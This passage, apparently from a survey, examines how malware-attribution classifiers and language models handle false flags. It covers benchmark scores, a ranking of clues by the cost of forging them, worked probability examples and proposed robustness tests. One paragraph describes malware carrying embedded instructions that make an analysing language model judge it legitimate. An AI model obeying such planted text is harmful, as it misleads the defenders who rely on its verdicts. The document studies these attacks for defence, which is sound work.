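Language models can read threat reports and logs along with code, so they could in principle use evidence that a list of words leaves out, such as bad grammar or an implausible motive. *AURA* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents work together on attribution. *LCC-LLM* (2026) describes a system built on roughly 34,000 Windows programs, partly because general-purpose models can report unsupported indicators and invent threat claims. Balassone and colleagues cite Mezzi and colleagues, who found that language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, especially when they had few labelled examples.

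Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (this is a different Meng from the one who altered contest programs). They gave 15 language models a wide range of security analysts' tasks, using written material rather than the malware itself. In one task, with about 900 cases, the models had to decide whether a clue was intentionally misleading, such as a string planted to imitate another group's tools.

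F1, the metric for this task, combines precision with the share of real false flags that the model found, and runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5 did best with 0.679, followed by Llama 3.1 70B with 0.672, Claude Sonnet 4 with 0.501 and Gemini 2.5 with 0.486. If half of the cases were false flags, a model that labelled every case a false flag would score 0.667. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these scores show how hard the task was for the models of 2025, not what current ones can do.

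The same models were much better at naming a likely culprit. GPT-5 chose the right threat group from a list 89 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 82 per cent. These scores may partly reflect memory, since the models were probably trained on many of the public reports about these groups. Lily, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, was narrowly the best of the 15 at matching material to a known style but the worst at detecting false flags, with a score of 0.286.

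Many of the models' errors resembled those of human analysts. When criminals exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit in 2023, one analysis attributed the attack to the group Silence because of a tool called Truebot, although later evidence pointed to another group, Cl0p. In another case, the analysis merged two attackers who used the same public exploit script and, for a time, the same hosting provider, although their malware and targets differed.

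Conflicting reports were the most common cause of failure for the general-purpose models. This is a serious weakness against false flags, which tend to produce such reports. In the weeks after the Olympic attack, a model searching the public record would have found analyses pointing to North Korea, China and Russia.

Meng and colleagues also asked models the same question about several versions of a case, changing details that should not affect the answer, such as the date and the victim's industry and location. They then favoured the answer that stayed the most consistent across versions. This raised GPT-5's false-flag score by 0.088, to 0.767, and the other models' scores by between 0.068 and 0.115. The choice of details is reasonable if models tend to rely on stereotypes about who attacks whom.

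But Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade consider the choice of victims harder to fake than most evidence. Meng and colleagues tell the model to rely instead on stable signs such as the attacker's techniques and tools, which would point to Iran whenever Turla used Iranian malware. The check therefore protects against some superficial clues but discards a few of the best ones. The improvement in the scores doesn't show how the check would handle a group that had stolen another's tools.

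Attackers can also mislead language models in a way that doesn't work on older classifiers, by putting text in a malware sample that the model may follow as an instruction. *ALIBI* (2026) examines text that makes a malicious program look legitimate to a language model analysing it, and cites a 2025 Check Point Research report of a malware prototype that contained such an instruction. This work concerns whether the model recognises the program as malicious, but text that can change that judgement could presumably also change its view of who wrote the program.

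## Building a classifier that expects deception

A classifier trained on labelled malware learns how often each clue appears in each group's files. It learns almost nothing about how often somebody else plants the clue, because successful forgeries are labelled as the framed group's work. The designer has to supply that information, which requires a description of the forger.

### What to assume about the forger

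Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, accepts any wrong answer and changes only bytes that don't affect how the program runs. These assumptions fit an attacker who wants to hide, but one who wants to frame another state needs the classifier to name that state, usually knows different things and can change much more.

The model by Baliga and colleagues predicts that framers will often choose an active group with a recognisable style, and victims readily believe accusations against an enemy they already suspect. The risk that a clue is planted therefore depends on which group it points to and who the victim is. Traces of Lazarus deserve more suspicion than traces of an obscure group, and Farsi text deserves more suspicion if the victim is in Israel than in Peru.

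A state rarely knows how a security company's private classifier works, but it can read the company's reports and download many of the same samples. The designer should assume that the forger knows everything public about the framed group, including any published classifier. A clue is easier to forge once a report has described it, as BAE's report did with Lazarus's wiping function, so the training data should record when each clue became public. A company can protect a clue by keeping it secret, but then outsiders cannot check the attributions that rely on it.

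An attacker framing another country can add strings, copy functions, replace a header or install another group's malware. Some of these forgeries take much more effort than others, so the classifier should trust a clue more if it is harder to forge.

### Ranking clues by the cost of forging them

The table ranks clues from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is a judgement based on the known cases, since nobody has measured the effort involved.

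| Clue | What a convincing forgery takes |
|---|---|
| Strings, build dates, file paths, language codes | Editing the file, and a native speaker if the text has to be grammatical |
| Records of build tools, such as the Rich header | Copying a block from a published sample, and using the same old tools if the record has to match the code |
| Functions or passwords from the framed group's known malware | A sample to copy from, and the skill to make the copy work |
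| Complete private tools | Stealing the tools or their source code |
| Commands sent from the framed group's servers | Breaking into the servers and keeping access |
| Habits inside victims' networks over months | Operators who know the other group's routine and never lapse into their own |
| Choice of victims over years | Spending years on targets that interest the framed state |

Open-source and leaked tools are missing from the table because anyone can use them, so they say little about who did.

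Some security companies already rank evidence in a similar way. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* gives examples of the scores that analysts at TrendAI assign before an investigation starts, using the Admiralty System's letters for reliability and numbers for credibility. A single IP address gets D4, "doubtful". A recurring forum nickname and a consistent choice of victims each get B2, and a custom malware loader gets A2. Hilt writes that easily faked evidence starts with a lower score, and that scoring has to assume some signals are deliberately misleading.

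The A2 score for custom tools is the weak point, because Turla stole custom Iranian tools and used them on new victims. A custom tool is good evidence of who wrote it but weaker evidence of who used it, so it needs separate scores for authorship and use. TrendAI's analysts also don't adjust these scores during an investigation. This keeps analysts consistent, but a tool's score should fall when somebody leaks or steals the tool.

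Habits rank high because they are hard to change. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* observes that intruders replace their tools but tend to keep the working methods they have learned. The ranking applies to detailed habits, such as the order in which operators search a new computer, because ATT&CK publishes lists of groups' techniques that an imitator could easily copy.

Even a very accurate classifier may rely on clues that are easy to fake. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why their network recognised malware from the same country. A country's hacking units may train their staff to prefer certain ways of injecting code into other programs, and they may all use the same development tools, such as one version of a compiler. A forger can install a compiler in an afternoon, but retraining programmers takes much longer. We can't tell from the network's accuracy how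 much it relied on programmers' habits and how much on their tools.

A malware file contains little of the evidence in the lower half of the table. Network records, not the sample, show who controlled a server and what the operators did over several months. APTMalware and AMG18, the collections used in the most recent tests, consist of files and labels, so a classifier trained on either will depend mostly on evidence that a forger can copy from other files.

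### How much a forgeable clue is worth

Invented figures can illustrate how much the risk of forgery should reduce a clue's weight. Suppose a string appears in 60 per cent of group X's malware and 2 per cent of other groups' malware. If nobody ever frames X, finding the string favours X by 30 to 1 (0.6 / 0.02).

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the samples from other groups are attempts to frame X, and that 90 per cent of those attempts include the string. The string then appears in this share of the samples that X did not write:

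0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.064

The string is now about 9 times as likely to appear in a sample from X as in one from another group (0.6 / 0.064). Only one in 20 of the other groups' samples is a false flag, but false flags make up 70 per cent of the other groups' samples that contain the string.

A second string with the same frequencies does not strengthen the case for X, because a forger who planted one string probably planted the other. Both strings appear in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of X's samples and in 0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.9², or about 4.1 per cent, of the rest. Together they therefore favour X by about 9 to 1, no more than one string did. A classifier that ignores forgery and treats the strings as independent will multiply 30 by 30 and favour X by 900 to 1. Correcting each string for forgery and then multiplying would give 88 to 1, which is still ten times too high.

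A clue that is hard to forge keeps most of its value as evidence. If framers reproduce it only 5 per cent of the time, it favours X by 0.6 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.05), or about 28 to 1.

The classifier still has to combine these ratios with how common X's malware is. If X wrote 10 per cent of the samples the classifier receives, the odds against X are 9 to 1 before it checks any clues. The table gives the probability that X wrote a sample after the classifier has found the clues listed.

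| Clues found | Probability of X if nobody frames X | Probability of X if 5% of other groups' samples frame X |
|---|---|---|
| One easy clue | 77% | 51% |
| Two easy clues | 99% | 49% |
| Five easy clues | Almost 100% | 23% |
| One hard clue | 77% | 76% |
| One easy and one hard clue | 99% | 94% |

In the row with five easy clues, the extra clues pointing to X make X less likely, because framers in this example include each clue 90 per cent of the time, while X's own malware contains it 60 per cent of the time. All five clues therefore appear in 59 per cent of the forgeries but in only 8 per cent of X's real samples. Kaspersky was similarly suspicious of the perfect match between Olympic Destroyer's header and Lazarus's.

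The fall depends on forgers being more consistent than the group they imitate. If forgers include each clue exactly as often as X does, the easy clues together can favour X by at most 1 / 0.05, or 20 to 1, however many there are. If forgers are less consistent than X, each extra clue strengthens the case for X. A designer who doesn't know how careful forgers are should at least limit the combined weight of the easy clues.

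The 5 per cent is the least certain figure, because the known cases don't show how often states frame each other, so the designer can try several values. If false flags make up 1 per cent of the other groups' samples, two easy clues give a probability of 82 per cent for X. If they make up 20 per cent, the probability falls to 20 per cent. With one easy and one hard clue, the probabilities are 98 and 81 per cent respectively. An answer that holds across the plausible range is fairly safe to report, but the classifier has reason to abstain if the answer depends on the unknown rate of forgery.

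### Changes to the classifier

The simplest remedy is to give less weight to features that anyone can add. A designer can remove them, or count all the clues that one edit could plant as a single clue, which roughly follows from the calculation. Either change lowers accuracy on samples without false flags, which probably make up most of the data. Removing the strings would protect the classifier built by Williams and colleagues from planted text, but would also remove its most useful evidence.

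Another remedy is to check each file's metadata against its contents, as Kaspersky did with the Rich header. Software can automate many of these checks, such as looking for a build date earlier than the libraries the program uses, two date records that disagree, or a language code that doesn't match the text. The classifier should discard a contradicted clue and also treat the contradiction as evidence. A header copied from Lazarus suggests that somebody wanted Lazarus blamed, which makes Lazarus a less likely author unless the group would frame itself.

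Contradictions also have innocent causes. Packers rearrange files, and developers combine old tools with new libraries. The designer therefore has to measure how often harmless programs fail each check. The checks also can't detect a forger who builds the malware with the right tools, or an intruder who uses another group's program unaltered.

Adversarial training could help a network resist false flags if researchers aimed it at a chosen wrong group, which Sun and colleagues did not do. Researchers would pick a group to frame, change a sample in the ways that most increase that group's score, and train the network to give the original answer anyway. AMG18 has 18 groups, so each sample could be used to frame 17 others. Trying them all would be slow, but researchers could concentrate on the groups that forgers are most likely to choose.

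The changes would also have to resemble real forgeries, using strings and header blocks from other groups' files instead of calculated bytes. A network learns to resist only the kinds of changes it was trained on, so this training would probably not prepare it for stolen tools. It may also reduce accuracy more than RoMA's training did, because a network that learns to rely less on strings loses some real evidence.

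### When to refuse, and which labels to trust

Abstaining on low scores won't catch a sample made to look like a known group's work, because such a sample can score high. A designer therefore needs a second test that runs the classifier again without the clues that are easy to fake. If the classifier then names a different group or none, the system should report that the sample resembles the first group only in ways that are easy to fake. This is more useful to an analyst than "unknown" because it identifies the group that may have been framed.

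The threshold for naming a group should depend on the harm a mistake would do. Williams and colleagues plan to study this, since confusing two related groups matters less than confusing groups from different countries. If a wrong accusation does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the classifier should name a group only when the probability of being right is above 90 per cent. In the example with 5 per cent forgeries, only an easy and a hard clue together meet that threshold.

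None of this helps much if the training labels are wrong. An audit would record who assigned each label, when, and on what evidence. Labels that rest only on strings or shared code should count for less than labels supported by server records, a confession or an indictment. The audit should also flag labels that come from the same report. Rosenberg and colleagues, for example, took their malware family names from a single company's antivirus product.

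Each sample also needs two labels, one for the group that wrote it and one for the group that used it. Neuron would have an Iranian author and, in some intrusions, a Russian user. A file alone can support only the author label, so a classifier whose only input is files should predict only that label.

An audit can't find a forgery that nobody has detected, and the best evidence for many labels is secret. An audit will also shrink data sets that are already small, and strict rules about evidence might leave the smallest groups with no samples. Giving doubtful labels less weight in training is better than deleting them.

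### Systems that reason with arguments

A classifier's score doesn't show an analyst which clue to doubt. Some researchers have therefore built systems that draw conclusions from written rules and display each step. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (2014) proposed an early one, InCA, partly because adversaries can easily plant false evidence. InCA assigns probabilities to evidence and applies its rules repeatedly to reach a conclusion.

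Karafili, Wang and Lupu (2019) describe a more detailed system, ABR, in *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks*. They wrote about 200 rules by hand from public reports on attacks such as WannaCry. The rules fall into technical, operational and strategic layers, following Rid and Buchanan's model in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* of how investigators reduce uncertainty.

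One technical rule treats a country as the possible origin of an attack if its main language appears in the code. An operational rule assigns a country a political motive if the victim's government has imposed sanctions on it. A strategic rule makes anyone with both the motive and the capability a possible culprit. When rules conflict, ABR follows a stated preference. For instance, a group that claims an attack becomes a suspect, but ABR drops the group if it lacked the capability.

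ABR can also reach a provisional conclusion by assuming a missing fact, so the analyst knows which fact to look for. Karafili and colleagues tried it on several known attacks. It attributed the 2012 attacks on American banks to Iran because the malware required skill, ABR's background data listed Iran as capable, and the United States had imposed sanctions that year. For the Sony attack, it named the Guardians of Peace, North Korea and also Iran, which had poor relations with the United States. It reached no conclusion about the Conficker worm. A list with one wrong country beside the accepted one can still help an investigator, but there were few examples, and they came from the same kind of public reports as the rules.

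Karafili and colleagues state that ABR assumes its evidence is correct, and a false flag breaks that assumption. The Russian commands in the Lazarus bank malware would make ABR list Russia as a possible origin. Another rule attributes malware to a group if it resembles that group's earlier malware and neither program was on the black market. Applied to Turla's use of Neuron, this rule would name the Iranian group, and every step of the reasoning ABR displays would look sound.

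However, a designer can add exceptions to such a system more easily than to a neural network, though each exception covers only a trick that somebody has already thought of. For example, the system could ignore foreign text when a native speaker judges that a translator produced it, or ignore shared code when a different group's servers controlled the malware.

A preference for one clue over another should reflect which is harder to fake. The example in *Argumentation-based Security for Social Good* (2017) gives more weight to an attack avoiding a country than to the location of an IP address. But a forger can make malware avoid a country with a few lines of code, which may be what happened with the ransomware in the Taiwanese bank theft.

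The first set of rules in the contest study by Nunes and colleagues was too strict. It cut the list of suspects from 19 teams to about six, but the true attacker was still on the list only 66 per cent of the time. One problem was a rule about timing, which often removed every team that had copied the exploit, leaving no suspects. The best version of the rules kept two or three more suspects than the one before it and named the right team more often. In a system that expects deception, lowering a suspect's ranking is safer than removing the suspect.

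### What human reviewers can add

A reviewer can consider evidence the classifier never received, such as whether the framed state had any reason to attack. TrendAI, like Unit 42, uses temporary names and a review board. According to Hilt, its analysts also build the strongest alternative explanation they can, and raise their confidence only once the evidence rules it out. When reviewers check a classifier's output, the alternatives they consider should always include the possibility that somebody else framed the group it named.

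A reviewer who first sees "Lazarus, 97 per cent" may look for reasons to agree. It would be better to show the reviewer the clues, and how hard each one is to forge, before the classifier's answer. General warnings about forgery are not enough, since the warned analysts in Simko and colleagues' experiment caught more forgeries but also wrongly rejected more genuine programs.

People also can't review every sample. A company could have them check attributions that depend on easily forged clues or might lead to a public accusation. Routine attributions would still go unchecked, so a forged sample among them could enter the training data.

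### A test for resistance to false flags

Accuracy on randomly selected samples shows very little about how well a classifier handles deception. Four further tests would show more, and researchers have already tried parts of most of them.

Test samples should be newer than the training samples and come from malware families the classifier has not seen. Rosenberg et al. split their samples by family, and Nunes et al. split theirs by date. But Sun et al. and Williams et al. used random splits for their main tests, with 80 per cent of the files for training.

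Each file should be dated by when somebody first reported or uploaded it, because a forger can change the build date. It would also be useful to train the classifier on the labels that analysts believed at the time and score its answers against the corrected labels. For Neuron, this would show whether the analysts' original mistake led the classifier to make new ones.

Researchers should also measure how often a forger can frame each group. They would alter samples from every other group to resemble that group and count how many the classifier attributes to it. They would repeat the test for forgers with different knowledge, from those who have only public reports to those who have a full copy of the classifier. They also need to count the unaltered samples that the classifier wrongly attributes to that group. Williams and colleagues' classifiers, for example, assigned many Gorgon Group samples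 to APT28 without forgery.

Researchers should publish the forger's success rate for each group, because an average would hide the highest rate, which matters most. If a forger could never frame 17 of 18 groups but succeeded 90 per cent of the time with the last one, the average would be 5 per cent. A forger who discovered this would always choose that group.

Researchers can also test a classifier on known false flags, provided that they keep those samples and their close relatives out of the training data. Olympic Destroyer is unusually useful for this because Kaspersky found one version of the wiper with the forged header and another with a header that seemed genuine. If a classifier names Lazarus only for the first version, the forged header caused the error. Naming no one would be an acceptable result for both versions.

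Too few false flags are known to measure a classifier's success rate against them. A classifier fooled by one false flag in four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten such tests in a row. The known cases may also be easier than the rest, because analysts managed to expose them. Language models may also have memorised the reports that explain each case.

The last test is to add another group's strings to a sample and see whether the classifier's answer changes. If the classifier works from extracted text, researchers can add the strings to that text without building altered malware. They should first add the same number of strings from harmless programs, to check whether extra text of any kind changes the answer. Then they can increase the number of borrowed strings until the answer changes. A classifier that ignores strings will pass easily, so researchers also have to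 report its accuracy on unaltered samples.

| Test | What researchers have done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New families | Rosenberg and colleagues, with two families | More families and countries |
| Newer samples | Nunes and colleagues, with contest attacks | State malware in order of discovery |
| Groups absent from training | Williams and colleagues, with up to 60 groups | Groups that imitate a known one |
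| Alteration towards any wrong group | Sun and colleagues | Meaningful changes, such as copied strings |
| Framing of a chosen group | Studies of contest code | A success rate for each group with malware |
| Known false flags | Written cases given to language models | The malware samples themselves |
| Another group's strings | None of these studies | The whole test |

The string test would be the easiest to start with, because Williams and colleagues' classifier already works from extracted strings and the test would need no samples beyond the public APTMalware collection.
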